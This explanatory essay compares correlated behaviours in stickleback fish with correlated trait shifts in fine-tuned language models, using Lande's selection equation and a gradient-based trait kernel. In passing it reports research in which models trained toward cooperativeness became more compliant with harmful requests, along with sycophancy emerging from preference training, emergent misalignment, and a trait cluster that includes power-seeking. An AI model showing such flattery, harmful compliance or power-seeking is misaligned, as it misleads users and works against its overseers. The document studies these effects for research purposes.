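# Adaptive and constraint explanations of correlated behaviour in models trained by gradient descent

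## Correlated behaviours in animals and in trained models

A behavioural syndrome is a correlation between different behaviours across the individuals of a population. For example, in some populations of the three-spined stickleback, a small fish, the individuals that attack rivals most readily also venture closest to predators. Biologists explain such correlations in two ways. The adaptive explanation is that selection favoured the combination of traits. The constraint explanation is that a shared mechanism, such as a hormone that affects both traits, makes it hard to change one without the other.

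Something similar appears to happen in large language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots. When a developer trains a model to change one behaviour, others change too. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, trained three models to give more cooperative answers, and all three then scored higher on compliance with harmful requests. An extreme case is emergent misalignment, in which a model behaves harmfully in a broad range of situations after further training on a narrow set of bad examples.

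Three differences make it harder to apply the two explanations to models than to fish. A biologist has to infer what selection favoured in a lake, whereas a model's developers wrote the training objective themselves. Most language models share one basic architecture, so they have much of their machinery in common from the start. Finally, an individual stickleback is easy to identify, but it is much less clear what counts as an individual when the subject is a model.

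### Two explanations and the stickleback evidence

*Behavioral syndromes* (Sih, Bell and Johnson, 2004) sets out the idea in a review covering spiders, salamanders, birds and fish. In a syndrome, individuals keep their ranking relative to one another across situations, even if they all change their behaviour. Every individual may become less active when a predator appears, for example, but the most active ones remain the most active. In one species of stream salamander, the larvae that move most in safe water also move most in water carrying the scent of predatory sunfish, and highly active larvae are more likely to be eaten when sunfish are near.

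Harmful effects of that kind make the constraint explanation attractive. In one fishing spider, some females attack every male they meet and so never mate. The biologists who described this proposed that the aggression carries over from feeding. Selection favours voracity in juveniles because food is scarce, and the voracity persists into adulthood, where it does harm. Huntingford, who documented the link between aggression and boldness in male sticklebacks in 1976, suggested that sex steroids might act on both behaviours.

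The constraint and adaptive explanations make different predictions about populations in different environments. Sih and colleagues argue that if a shared mechanism links boldness to aggression, the correlation should appear in every population of the species, and populations that are bolder on average should also be more aggressive on average. If selection produced the correlation, it should vary between populations wherever their environments favour different combinations of the two traits. Such variation counts against a rigid constraint, but a correlation found in every population doesn't rule out adaptation, because every environment sampled may happen to favour it.

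In 2005 Alison Bell applied the test to two Californian stickleback populations. Bell measured aggression and boldness in wild-caught fish and their offspring, because comparing relatives can show whether a correlation is partly heritable. The two behaviours were correlated in one population but not in the other. This counts against a rigid constraint, though two populations can differ for many reasons, including chance. Separating adaptation from chance requires several populations of each kind.

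In 2007, Niels Dingemanse and others published a comparison of twelve populations in Wales. Dingemanse, Barber and Dochtermann (2020) report in *Non-consumptive effects of predation* that aggressiveness, exploration and the inspection of predators were more tightly correlated in the six populations with a history of fish predation than in the six without. The adaptive explanation predicts this pattern, but the pattern does not show how predators bring the correlation about.

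Bell and Sih took up that question in the same year by following individual fish. They marked sticklebacks, scored each for boldness and aggression, exposed them to trout that could eat them, and scored the survivors again. The two traits were correlated only after the exposure. Part of the change came from selection, since the trout ate fish with some combinations of traits more often than others. The rest came from plasticity, as surviving fish changed their behaviour to different degrees. Dingemanse and colleagues report that the average fish became less aggressive under risk but no less bold, and that the changes in individuals' ranking were in aggression.

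Later results have been less consistent. Dingemanse and colleagues bred 84 families of sticklebacks from two of the Welsh populations and split each clutch of eggs. Half the young grew up with regular visits from a live perch, chases by a model perch and water that smelled of perch; the other half got a stone, a metal rod and plain water as controls. Exposure to these threats, without any deaths, did not strengthen the genetic correlations among the behaviours. Miller, Samuk and Rennison, in *An experimental test of the effect of predation upon behaviour*, raised hybrid sticklebacks with and without trout and found that the trout had little effect on behaviour.

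The answer may also depend on the behaviour. In *Diversifying and correlational selection on behavior toward conspecific and heterospecific competitors*, Peiman and Robinson (2012) compared brook sticklebacks, a related species, from six Canadian lakes, three of which also held a competing species. They asked whether a fish treats its own species and the competitor alike. Sociability toward the two was consistently correlated in the lakes with competitors and rarely elsewhere, which suggests correlational selection, meaning selection on the combination. The correlations for aggression and activity were unrelated to the competitor's presence, and Peiman and Robinson suspect shared genetic control.

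Syndromes that can evolve may still constrain adaptation in the meantime. Dochtermann and Dingemanse (2013), in *Behavioral syndromes as evolutionary constraints*, collected 35 published G matrices, which are tables of the heritable variation and covariation among behaviours. They calculated each population's capacity to respond to selection as a fraction of what it would be if the traits varied independently. The average was 0.67, a loss of about a third. For the Navarro River population, one of Bell's two, it was 0.485. Bell's fish show most clearly that the correlation differs between populations, but those from the Navarro River also seem to be among the more constrained in the short run.

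### How a language model acquires its behaviour

A language model is a very large formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small model from Meta, has about eight billion of them. A user supplies a text prompt, and the formula calculates a probability for every word or part of a word that might come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete.

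Training sets a model's parameters by reducing a loss, a number that measures how badly the model does on a batch of examples. In the simplest case, the loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the word that came next. Gradient descent calculates how much a slight increase in each parameter would raise or lower the loss. It then moves each parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this with another batch. The model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so a step that improves its answer to one question can change its answers to others.

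Developers train these models in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across an enormous collection of text. The result, called a base model, continues any document plausibly but is not a very good assistant. Supervised fine-tuning then trains the model on a much smaller set of prompts paired with answers that the developer wants it to imitate. This set is sometimes very small. Hunter and colleagues, for example, used 50 demonstrations for each trait.

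In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers instead of imitating given ones. A person or a program gives each answer a score, called the reward, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. In Hunter and colleagues' version, the model wrote eight answers to each of ten prompts at every training step, and a second language model graded how strongly each answer showed the desired trait. Preference training, a related method, uses pairs of answers in which one is marked as better.

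*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) studies how unwanted habits arise as Llama-3.1-8B goes from base model through supervised fine-tuning to preference training. The paper produces most of these habits by doctoring the training data, but sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree, emerged from ordinary preference training.

Here, a model's trait is a behavioural tendency scored as an average over many test prompts. Hunter and colleagues asked at least 100 test questions per trait and had the grading model score each answer from 0 to 100. Their 24 traits include some with obvious human counterparts, such as agreeableness and spitefulness, and some without, such as claiming to be superintelligent.

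Gradient descent adjusts one set of parameters rather than removing the worst models from a group of competitors, so nothing in it corresponds to trout eating some of the fish. We therefore need to ask what counts as the population.

### What counts as an individual

A correlation is measured across a set of things. Researchers studying models have used at least three different sets, often using the same vocabulary of personality and traits.

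One option is to treat separately trained models as the individuals. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave a 300-item personality questionnaire to 56 models and compared them with about 21,000 people. People who agree that they worry about things tend to disagree that they keep their cool, so across people the average ratings for the two kinds of item are negatively correlated, at −0.82. Across the models the correlation was +0.68. Models that rated one kind of statement highly tended to rate its opposite highly too, so neuroticism was not what varied most between them.

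Even so, separately trained models are not interchangeable. Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, had ten models rate more than 100,000 words on qualities such as concreteness and morality. After they subtracted what all the models agreed on and each model's general lean towards high or low ratings, about 17 per cent of the variation still came from how particular models rated particular words. A model's oddities on one scale also helped to predict its oddities on another. The models are therefore individuals of a sort, but hardly independent ones, since two belong to Alibaba's Qwen3 family and two to OpenAI's gpt-oss family. The set arguably resembles a handful of partly related populations more than ten fish from one lake.

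Another option is to fine-tune many copies of one model, each in a different way. The experimenter then knows exactly what distinguishes the copies. *Experiences Build Characters* (2026) uses a set of this general kind. It scores each model variant on a multiple-choice personality test, then looks for correlations across the variants between trait scores and task performance.

Researchers can create a population without any training by giving a single model many prompts. In *The Personality Trap* (2026), models answered questionnaires in the role of one described character after another, and the answers formed a synthetic sample of people. The sample reproduced some familiar correlations, such as a moderate one between extraversion and openness, but not others. Psychoticism, a trait that covers coldness and hostility, should correlate negatively with agreeableness, but the correlation was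 weak, and for one small model it was positive.

*Among-year variation in the repeatability, within- and between-individual, and phenotypic correlations* stresses that a behavioural syndrome in animals is a correlation between individuals, which researchers can establish only by measuring the same individuals repeatedly. Without repeated measurements, they cannot separate it from the correlation within individuals, which arises when each animal adjusts two behaviours to the same change in its surroundings. For models, the prompt corresponds to the surroundings, and the two correlations can have opposite signs. If three fine-tuned copies of a model score 20, 50 and 80 on flattery and have the same scores on risk-taking, the correlation across copies is perfect. If a prompt asking for flattery then raises flattery by ten points in every copy and lowers risk-taking by ten, the traits are negatively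 correlated within each copy, but the correlation across copies is still perfect.

Something similar happens between populations of real fish. Herczeg, Gonda and Merilä, in *Predation mediated population divergence in complex behaviour of nine-spined stickleback (Pungitius pungitius)*, raised fish from two marine populations and two ponds free of predatory fish. The pond fish were bolder and more aggressive than the marine fish, so a comparison of the populations alone would have shown the two traits rising together. Yet the researchers found little evidence of behavioural syndromes, and concluded that the traits had most probably evolved separately, several times.

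Hunter and colleagues provide the best measurements of how much the choice of training or prompting method matters for language models. They pushed models towards each of their 24 traits by several methods and recorded the spillover, meaning the measured change in trait B after a push towards trait A. Each method gives a table with a row for every trait pushed and a column for every trait measured. The correlation between two tables is 1 if they rank their cells in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. For the chat version of Qwen3.5-9B, a small model from Alibaba, the correlation between fine-tuning and a prompt containing eight worked examples was 0.16. The eight examples came from the same pool of 50 used for fine-tuning, so nearly the same material had almost unrelated side effects depending on whether it was placed in the prompt or used to train the model. For the base version,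 the correlation was 0.67.

| What was compared with the spillover from supervised fine-tuning | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning of the other models | 0.71 |
| A written instruction to show the trait, same model | 0.58 |
| Reinforcement learning, same model | 0.42 |
| Eight examples in the prompt, base version of Qwen3.5-9B | 0.67 |
| Eight examples in the prompt, chat version of Qwen3.5-9B | 0.16 |

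A different model trained in the same way was a better predictor than the same model changed in a different way. By the stickleback test, this seems to support the constraint explanation, because the pattern recurs from one population to the next. But the models also shared their training examples, which could produce the same agreement. Hunter and colleagues also ran each combination only once, so the smaller differences in the table deserve little weight.

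Two copies of one model can differ just as sharply. In *Behavioral Couplings* (2026), a first round of fine-tuning linked two behaviours for each of three profiles with names like Acaciawl and Ducky. When the researchers then prompted the model to show one behaviour, the other appeared in up to 56, 47 and 45 per cent of the answers for the three profiles. The same prompts never produced the other behaviour in the model without that fine-tuning, so anyone who tested only that model would have correctly reported no connection between the two.

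Of the three candidates, fine-tuned copies come closest to what the adaptive and constraint explanations are about. The copies differ in their parameters, which stay fixed across prompts much as an animal's genes stay fixed across situations, and the question of interest is how training on one trait affects another. Differences between prompts correspond better to the plasticity that Bell and Sih saw in their surviving fish. However, a population of copies is unusual in that the experimenter chooses its members. When Hunter and colleagues looked for clusters of traits, they pooled between 73 and 89 altered versions of each model, some prompted and some fine-tuned, and found three clusters that recurred in all three models. One cluster contains narcissism, risk-taking, power-seeking and sycophancy. The recurrence is impressive, but the researchers chose which traits to alter, and a different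 list might have yielded different clusters.

Suppose that training a model towards trait A has also changed trait B. The change could be an optimized package, where the model learned A and B together because the combination itself lowered the loss or raised the reward. It could be a shared-parameter side effect, where training changed parameters to produce A and those parameters also affect B. Or it could be a data artifact, where the examples that displayed A also happened to display B, or the test for B partly measures A.

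## How a change in one trait moves another: the mathematics of selection and of gradient descent

Breeders who select on one trait often change another. In experiments that Grabowski (2018) cites, researchers selected laboratory animals on brain size or body size, and the other trait also changed. Biologists call this a correlated response and predict it with an equation that Russell Lande published in 1979. One small step of gradient descent obeys an equation of almost the same form. Comparing the two equations shows how shared machinery and the training data each contribute to a correlated shift, but a single measured shift is not enough to separate their contributions.

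### Lande's equation

Suppose every animal in a population has a heritable value for trait A, another for trait B, and a relative fitness, which is its number of surviving offspring divided by the population's average. If offspring inherit their parents' values, the next generation's average for B is the parents' average weighted by fitness. The change in the average therefore equals the covariance between relative fitness and B, which is positive if animals with high values of B have more surviving offspring.

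The next step is to approximate fitness by a straight-line formula: a constant, plus βA times the value of A, plus βB times the value of B, plus an error unrelated to either trait. Here βA is the rise in fitness per unit of A among animals with the same B. Together βA and βB make up the selection gradient, β. Substituting the formula into the covariance gives

ΔA = var(A) × βA + cov(A, B) × βB

ΔB = cov(A, B) × βA + var(B) × βB

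The variances and the covariance form the G matrix, so both lines can be written together as Δz = Gβ, where Δz lists the changes in the trait averages. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (Frank, 2025) derives this equation from the Price equation, an identity that splits any change in a population's average into a part from changing frequencies and a part from changes in the individuals themselves.

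The constraint explanation corresponds to one term in the second line. Suppose aggression shortens a stickleback's life and boldness by itself has no effect on survival. Then the β for boldness is zero, but average boldness still falls by the covariance times the β for aggression.

### The same equation for a network

A language model has one list of parameters, θ, instead of a population. Each trait is a function of those parameters, and its gradient lists how fast it changes with each parameter. The Jacobian, J, is the matrix whose rows are these gradients. A small change in the parameters, Δθ, changes the traits by approximately JΔθ.

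Assume for the moment that the training loss L depends on the parameters only through the traits, as if a developer graded the model on nothing but its scores for A and B. Let ∇L be the list of slopes of the loss, one for each trait. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters is Jᵀ∇L, where Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns exchanged. Gradient descent moves the parameters against this gradient, by an amount that depends on a small number η, the learning rate:

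Δθ = −ηJᵀ∇L

Δz = JΔθ = −ηJJᵀ∇L

The trait kernel, K = JJᵀ, takes the place of G in Lande's equation. The vector −η∇L, called the "push" here, takes the place of β. The push on a trait is positive if the loss would fall as the trait rose.

Each entry of K is the inner product of two traits' gradients, found by multiplying the gradients parameter by parameter and adding the results. The entry for A and B is large if the same parameters raise both traits, negative if parameters that raise A mostly lower B, and zero if the traits share no parameters or if the positive and negative products cancel. Machine-learning researchers have used the same construction since 2018, calling it the neural tangent kernel. *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) defines it as the inner product of the gradients of a network's output at two inputs.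 The trait kernel uses the gradients of two traits instead.

K can also be read literally as a G matrix. If we made thousands of copies of the network and added a small, independent random number to every parameter of every copy, the copies would differ in their traits. The matrix of variances and covariances of those traits would be K multiplied by the variance of the added numbers. A step of gradient descent moves the real network's traits in the same direction that selection would move the average traits of the copies.

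### An example with two traits

In a network with only two parameters, raising the first by one unit might raise A by 1 and B by 0.6, while raising the second by one unit does not change A and raises B by 0.8. The gradients of A and B are then (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and their inner products give K = [[1, 0.6], [0.6, 1]].

A push of 1 on A alone moves the first parameter by one unit, so A rises by 1 and B by 0.6. Nothing in the loss depended on B, so its change is purely a side effect of shared parameters. Now suppose the training data also push B by 0.3, perhaps because some examples that display A happen to display B. A then rises by 1 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 1.18, and B by 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9.

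Real training losses depend on particular examples rather than on two trait scores, so B changes by −η times the inner product of B's gradient with the gradient of the loss on those examples. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper on models that refuse harmless requests, gives the corresponding formula for single prompts. After one step of training on one prompt, the change in the model's log-probabilities on another is −η times the product of three matrices, plus a remainder that grows with the square of η. One matrix holds the slopes of the loss on the training example, one is the kernel linking the two prompts, and one converts changes in the network's raw output scores into changes in log-probability. The paper applies the formula only to the first word or word-piece of an answer, because each later one depends on those before it. A trait score averaged over whole answers is even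 further from the simple case.

The two-trait equation still holds, because any loss gradient can be split into a weighted sum of the gradients of A and B, plus a remainder at right angles to both. The remainder changes the network but, to a first approximation, does not change either trait. The weights multiplied by −η are the pushes, and Δz is still K times the push.

An experimenter who sees only the shift in the two traits cannot work out which overlap and pushes produced it. The shift of (1.18, 0.9) came from an overlap of 0.6 and pushes of 1 on A and 0.3 on B, but an overlap of about 0.76, with a push of 1.18 on A and none on B, would produce the same shift. Even if the diagonal of K is known to be 1, the experimenter has two measurements and three unknowns. A large spillover is therefore compatible with strong sharing of parameters, with data that push on both traits, and with any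 mixture of the two.

An experimenter with access to the parameters can calculate the gradients to obtain K, then invert the equation to recover the pushes of 1 and 0.3 from the changes (1.18, 0.9). Evolutionary biologists do the same when they infer selection from estimates of G and the response. But a calculated push on B does not by itself prove a data artifact, because the gradient of the loss on fifty training examples differs from the gradient of trait A, which depends on the test prompts. The loss on those examples might depend on parameters that matter for B and hardly matter for the test of A. The calculation would then give a push on B even if no reader could find any B in the examples.

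*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) measures overlaps of this general kind by comparing the gradients that individual examples from two fine-tuning datasets produce in the output stage of a network's last attention layer. Gradients from the same dataset were often aligned, while gradients from different datasets were often at right angles or opposed. But the calculation first subtracted the average gradient, which removes whatever the examples had in common. The kernel includes that common part, so two datasets can look opposed after the subtraction and still move a trait in the same direction.

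### How much a correlation slows separate change

With an overlap of 0.6, can training raise A and leave B alone? It can, if the data push B down by just enough to cancel the spillover. The responses to several pushes in the example are:

| Push on A | Push on B | Change in A | Change in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 1.18 | 0.9 |
| 1 | −0.6 | 0.64 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
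| 1 | −1 | 0.4 | −0.4 |

In the third row, B stays still and A rises by 0.64 instead of 1. Hansen and Houle (2008), in *Measuring and comparing evolvability and constraint in multivariate characters*, call this fraction the trait's autonomy, meaning the share of its heritable variation that is independent of the other traits. Autonomy equals 1 minus the squared multiple correlation. For two traits with correlation r, it is 1 − r², here 1 − 0.36 = 0.64.

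Under this formula, a correlation below 1 slows separate change but does not prevent it. At a correlation of 0.9, the autonomy is 0.19, so moving A alone takes about five times the push it would take if the traits were independent. At 0.99, it takes about fifty times. The autonomy reaches zero only at a correlation of exactly 1, where no push of any size can separate the traits. A developer who wants more of A and no more of B can usually get it, but this requires extra training and examples that work against B.

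Correlations also increase the response to selection in some directions. A push of 1 on both traits moves each by 1.6, more than if they were independent, while pushing them in opposite directions moves each by only 0.4. Hansen and Houle prove that covariances don't change the response along the direction of selection when it is averaged over all directions. Correlations reduce this average only when something holds the other traits in place.

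Low autonomy may matter little over long periods. Hansen and Houle used their G matrix for wing shape in the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* to calculate how readily it could evolve the wing shapes of seven related species. The autonomies in those seven directions ranged from 0.08 to 0.44. Even so, under steady selection of a standard strength that kept the population on a straight path, reaching those shapes would take between about 3,400 and 9,900 generations. These flies have been diverging for up to 50 million years or more. The calculation treats G as constant, which is a strong assumption over thousands of generations.

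Dochtermann and Dingemanse found an average autonomy of 0.67 for behavioural G matrices, taken over all directions of selection. The comparable average for the example above is 0.80, not 0.64. Two equally variable traits would need a correlation of about 0.74 to have an average autonomy of 0.67, so the typical behavioural syndrome in the collection constrains evolution rather more than the example does. Dochtermann and Dingemanse took the matrices from 15 studies and corrected for sampling error, which makes even uncorrelated traits look slightly constrained. They also converted published average correlations for other kinds of trait into autonomies and got 0.87 for body measurements and 0.82 for life-history traits such as fecundity. The comparison with these traits is rough, because it uses only one average correlation for each kind and the behavioural average has a standard error of 0.08.

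Whether a figure like 0.67 is low depends partly on what one expected. Brommer (2014), in *Using average autonomy to test whether behavioral syndromes constrain evolution*, points out that an average autonomy alone does not show whether the constraint is significant, and proposes a statistical test. An average over all directions may also be a poor guide to the one direction in which selection in a lake, or a developer's training, pushes the traits.

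### Shared genes, associated genes and shared parameters

Genetic correlations have two sources. In pleiotropy, one gene affects both traits. In linkage disequilibrium, different genes affect the two traits, but variants that raise A tend to occur in the same animals as variants that raise B. Grabowski attributes the shared variation in brain and body size largely to pleiotropy.

The formula G = JVJᵀ includes both sources. J now holds the effects of each gene on each trait, including pleiotropic effects. V is the table of variances and covariances of the genes themselves, and it includes linkage disequilibrium because it records how often their variants occur together.

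Suppose that in one population, one gene affects A by 1 and B by 0.6, a second gene affects only B, by 0.8, and the two vary independently. Then G = [[1, 0.6], [0.6, 1]], the same numbers as in the network. In another population, one gene affects only A and another affects only B, but their variants are correlated at 0.6. G is the same, so Lande's equation predicts the same response to a generation of selection in both populations.

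The difference appears in later generations, because in a randomly mating population the reshuffling of genes halves the association between unlinked genes every generation. The covariance of 0.6 in the second population would fall to 0.3 and then to 0.15 unless selection kept renewing it, while the covariance in the first would not change. Correlational selection can create such associations, which is how the adaptive explanation accounts for covariances in G. Dochtermann and Dingemanse note that correlations of this origin should erode quickly once selection changes or relaxes. They suggest testing for them by selecting for combinations of traits that oppose the correlation.

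Shared parameters closely match pleiotropy, because in both cases one adjustable thing affects two traits, which is a property of J. Linkage disequilibrium is part of G, but K contains nothing like it. This is because plain gradient descent moves every parameter in proportion to its own slope, which amounts to setting V to the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The co-occurrence of traits in training data resembles linkage disequilibrium in that the traits go together without any shared machinery, but it enters the equation through the push. A developer who removes the examples that show both traits changes the push at once and leaves K as it was.

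K also depends on earlier training, so machinery and data are not fully separate. A network pretrained on data in which A and B consistently appeared together may use the same parameters for both. Fine-tuning on examples of A alone would then raise B. An explanation based on K would correctly attribute that change to shared parameters, even though the sharing began as a pattern in the data.

More fundamentally, G describes variation among individuals, whereas K is defined for a single network at one point in its training and requires no such variation. A population of identical clones has a G of zero and cannot respond to selection until mutation introduces variation. As Frank notes, strong selection also reduces the variance in the direction it favours, because the best variants spread and displace the rest, and the response slows until mutation restores the variance. Training changes K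 too, but not by using up a stock of variants.

### Whether the spillover is the same in both directions

An inner product does not depend on the order of its terms, so K is symmetric, and so is G. This means a unit push on A moves B exactly as much as a unit push on B moves A. *Empirical influence functions to understand the logic of fine-tuning* (2024) notes the same symmetry between single training examples: where the kernel approximation is good, the model learns as much about the second example from the first as it learns about the first from the second. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) gives a symmetry theorem for a single training step.

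The prediction concerns equal pushes, which need not change the trained traits equally. If B's gradient in the example were twice as long, K would be [[1, 1.2], [1.2, 4]]. Raising A by one unit would then raise B by 1.2, while raising B by one unit would take a push of only 0.25 and raise A by 0.3. An experimenter who trained each trait until it had risen by one unit would therefore find a fourfold difference in spillover, even though the kernel is symmetric. The spillover tables of Hunter and colleagues cover both directions for every pair of traits, but they need to be adjusted for this effect before they can be used to test the prediction.

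Breeders found that correlated responses are often asymmetrical. Bohren, Hill and Robertson (1966), in *Some observations on asymmetrical correlated responses to selection*, used a computer to track gene frequencies over generations of selection for several kinds of gene effects. The covariance between two traits is a sum of contributions from many genes, some positive and some negative. Selection on A changes the frequencies of some of these genes faster than selection on B does, so the covariance soon depends on which trait the breeder selects. Bohren and colleagues concluded that symmetry in an experiment would be "perhaps more surprising than asymmetry". Predicting a response over many generations would require new estimates of G in every generation.

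A beetle experiment shows how large the effect can be. The seed beetle *Stator limbatus* lays large eggs on the seeds of blue paloverde, where larvae from small eggs often die, and small eggs on cat-claw acacia, where egg size hardly affects survival. Czesak, Fox and Wolf (2006), in *Experimental Evolution of Phenotypic Plasticity*, treated egg size on each plant as a separate trait. By comparing relatives, they estimated the genetic correlation between the two at 0.99. They then bred beetles for nine generations, each time from the females with the largest or the smallest eggs on one of the two plants, and measured the eggs on both. From the responses they calculated the correlation that would account for what had happened. Each cell gives the results for two replicate lines:

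| Trait under selection | Selected for larger eggs | Selected for smaller eggs |
|---|---|---|
| Egg size on acacia | 0.45, 0.39 | 0.91, 0.71 |
| Egg size on paloverde | 0.75, 0.97 | 0.77, 0.71 |

The eight numbers depend on which trait the researchers selected and, for eggs on acacia, also on the direction of selection. If the correlation were a constant 0.99, all eight would be close to 0.99.

Czesak and colleagues explain the pattern with a model of two genes. One affects egg size on both plants equally, and the other affects it only on paloverde. Selection on acacia eggs can act only on the shared gene. A gene contributes variance in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is the frequency of one of its two variants. Suppose the shared gene's variant for larger eggs starts at a frequency of 0.65. Selection for larger eggs moves the frequency towards 1, and by 0.95 p(1 − p) has dropped from 0.23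 to 0.05. The shared gene then contributes little variance while the paloverde gene contributes as much as before, so the correlation falls sharply. Selection for smaller eggs first takes the frequency through 0.5, where the variance is greatest, so the correlation stays high for longer. The beetles surely have more than two genes for egg size, but the same reasoning applies to any number.

Long training runs can break the symmetry of K in a similar way. K is symmetric at every point, but a thousand steps of learning A take the network to a different point than learning B would, and K can differ between the two. The factor p(1 − p) also reappears. If a trait is the probability p of answering yes to a question, its slope with respect to the network's raw score for yes is p(1 − p), so small changes in the score barely move a trait that is close to 0 or 1.

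How much K changes during fine-tuning therefore matters, and most of the theory suggests that it may change little. *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning* proves that the neural tangent kernel of a pretrained transformer stays stable during training if the network is wide enough. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) keeps the kernel constant by adding a penalty that pulls the parameters towards their original values. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* cites evidence from Ren and Sutherland for a weaker property, that the relative influence of one example on others stays roughly stable as a language model is fine-tuned.

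*A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2022) gives a reason for this stability, using a very wide three-layer network. The largest correction to the kernel approximation after one step is proportional to the square of the loss's slope with respect to the output. That slope is sizeable in pretraining, but the paper assumes it is small in fine-tuning because the pretrained model is already nearly right on the new task. This assumption fits a developer refining a capable assistant, but it seems less safe in studies of emergent misalignment, where researchers train a polite model on harmful answers that it would almost never have given.

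The optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes, also affects how traits move together. Many optimizers first multiply the gradient by a matrix M, so the traits respond through JMJᵀ instead of JJᵀ. In the two-parameter network, if M makes the first parameter move four times as far for the same slope, the effective kernel becomes [[4, 2.4], [2.4, 2.08]] and the correlation between the traits rises from 0.6 to 0.83. If M speeds up the second parameter by the same factor instead, the correlation falls to 0.35. Two developers who start from the same network and use the same data could therefore get different amounts of spillover if they choose different optimizers.

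A fixed M of this kind keeps the kernel symmetric. Adam, a widely used optimizer, instead builds its M from the gradients of its own run. On its first step it moves every parameter that has a nonzero slope by about the same distance, regardless of the slope's size. In the two-parameter network, training on A moves only the first parameter, and a step of one unit raises B by 0.6. Training on B moves both parameters by one unit, which raises A by 1 and B by 1.4. The spillover is therefore asymmetric after a single step, even though K is symmetric. An asymmetric result in a language model is thus weak evidence against a shared-parameter side effect.

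### Selection and gradient descent as one formula

Frank generalizes the resemblance between Lande's equation and gradient descent into what he calls a universal law, Δθ = Mf + b + ξ. The force f is the slope of performance, M rescales it, b includes momentum and other systematic changes, and ξ is noise. In natural selection, M is the covariance matrix of the traits and f is the regression of fitness on them, so Mf is Lande's Gβ. As variation in the population shrinks toward zero, the regression slope approaches an ordinary gradient. In plain gradient descent, M is the learning rate times the identity matrix. Adam adds momentum and an M that changes during training.

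Frank states that the law is a mathematical structure, not an empirical hypothesis. The Price equation is true of any change because it only rearranges the definition of an average, and the formula inherits that generality. Frank's main distinction is that natural processes set M in biology, whereas the designer of an algorithm chooses it. This matters a good deal for correlated traits because the G matrix of a stickleback population is a fact about the fish, while the corresponding matrix for a model depends partly on the network and partly on the chosen optimizer.

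Grimmer (2026), in *Direct From Darwin*, describes Frank's law as "taxonomic rather than generative", meaning that it can label the parts of an algorithm but cannot establish whether any evolving population would behave that way. Grimmer proves a more specific result for asexual organisms whose genotypes vary continuously. The proof divides a large population into small lineages and follows one, repeatedly narrowing it to a random part so that its variance stays small. The lineage's average genotype moves by gradient ascent on the logarithm of fitness, with the lineage's variance as the learning rate and noise from the random choices. Weighting the lineages by their accumulated fitness and combining them recovers the whole population's evolution exactly, provided that each lineage is followed without approximation.

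The variance of the noise must equal the variance that mutation adds in each generation, minus any increase in the learning rate. For example, if mutation adds 0.001 and the learning rate falls from 0.010 to 0.008, the noise must have a variance of 0.003. Grimmer describes gradient methods that satisfy this relation as faithful simulations of evolution, as long as the lineage's variance is small compared with the scale on which the fitness landscape curves.

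Adam fails the test for two reasons. Its momentum keeps the parameters moving even where the slope is zero, whereas a lineage cannot adapt without selection. Its rescaling also depends on the gradient at the current point, whereas in Grimmer's construction the variance must be set before the lineage reaches that point. Grimmer fixes both problems in a modified version of Adam, so the obstacle is not fundamental, but developers who train models with ordinary Adam do not use that version, and they do not normally add the required noise. Ordinary training does have some randomness because each batch contains different examples, but in Grimmer's scheme this corresponds to an environment that changes between generations.

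The theorem also covers asexual populations, which differ from those in which biologists study behavioural syndromes. Asexual organisms pass on their whole genomes, apart from mutations, so no reshuffling separates genes that happen to occur together. In sticklebacks, reshuffling eventually distinguishes linkage disequilibrium from pleiotropy. Without it, an association between genes can persist almost as if one gene affected both traits.

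Even if the two equations were perfectly equivalent, they would not settle whether the adaptive or the constraint explanation is correct. Both hold whether B changed because its gradient overlaps with A's or because the data put pressure on B directly, and neither explains why the overlap has the value it does. Both also take the pressure on the traits as an input, without explaining it. A developer can calculate ∇L exactly for any batch of examples, but the result depends on which examples someone collected, and it may favour traits that nobody meant to reward.

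## What counts as adaptive when the objective is known

Biologists have to infer what selection favoured, but a language model's developers wrote down its training loss. A combination of traits is adaptive if the optimization favoured it, so inspecting the loss seems to be enough to find the adaptive combinations.

The conclusion doesn't follow, however. The formula for a loss contains very little information about behaviour, and "favoured" can mean several things.

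### What the developers wrote down

The pretraining loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each next word, averaged over the text. Supervised fine-tuning normally uses the same formula. A developer could use it to train one model to be polite and another to be insulting by changing only the demonstrations. So most of the information about what training favours is in the data, and pretraining uses far more text than anyone could read.

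The objective also changes between stages of training. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes the safety training OpenAI used for GPT-5. In the supervised stage, an existing model receives a prompt and a written safety policy, reasons about the policy and answers. A second model, also given the policy, filters out unsafe answers. The model in training then learns to produce the remaining reasoning and answers from the prompt alone. In the reinforcement learning stage, two reward models score each of its answers between 0 and 1, one for helpfulness (h) and one for safety (s). The reward is h × s.

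This formula is even shorter than the pretraining loss, but h and s are the outputs of trained models, which a developer can't read like a formula. The written policy defines which answers should count as safe, but the scores determine what training favours, and they may depart from the policy on any given answer. Learned preferences can also reward things nobody asked for, which is presumably how sycophancy emerged from ordinary preference training in *Anatomy of Post-Training*.

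When a model is trained on a series of objectives, a combination of behaviours that pretraining favoured may survive fine-tuning because no later stage discouraged it, much as the voracity that helps a juvenile fishing spider may persist in the adult. Someone who looked only at the final reward would find no reason for the combination and might wrongly conclude that it had never been useful.

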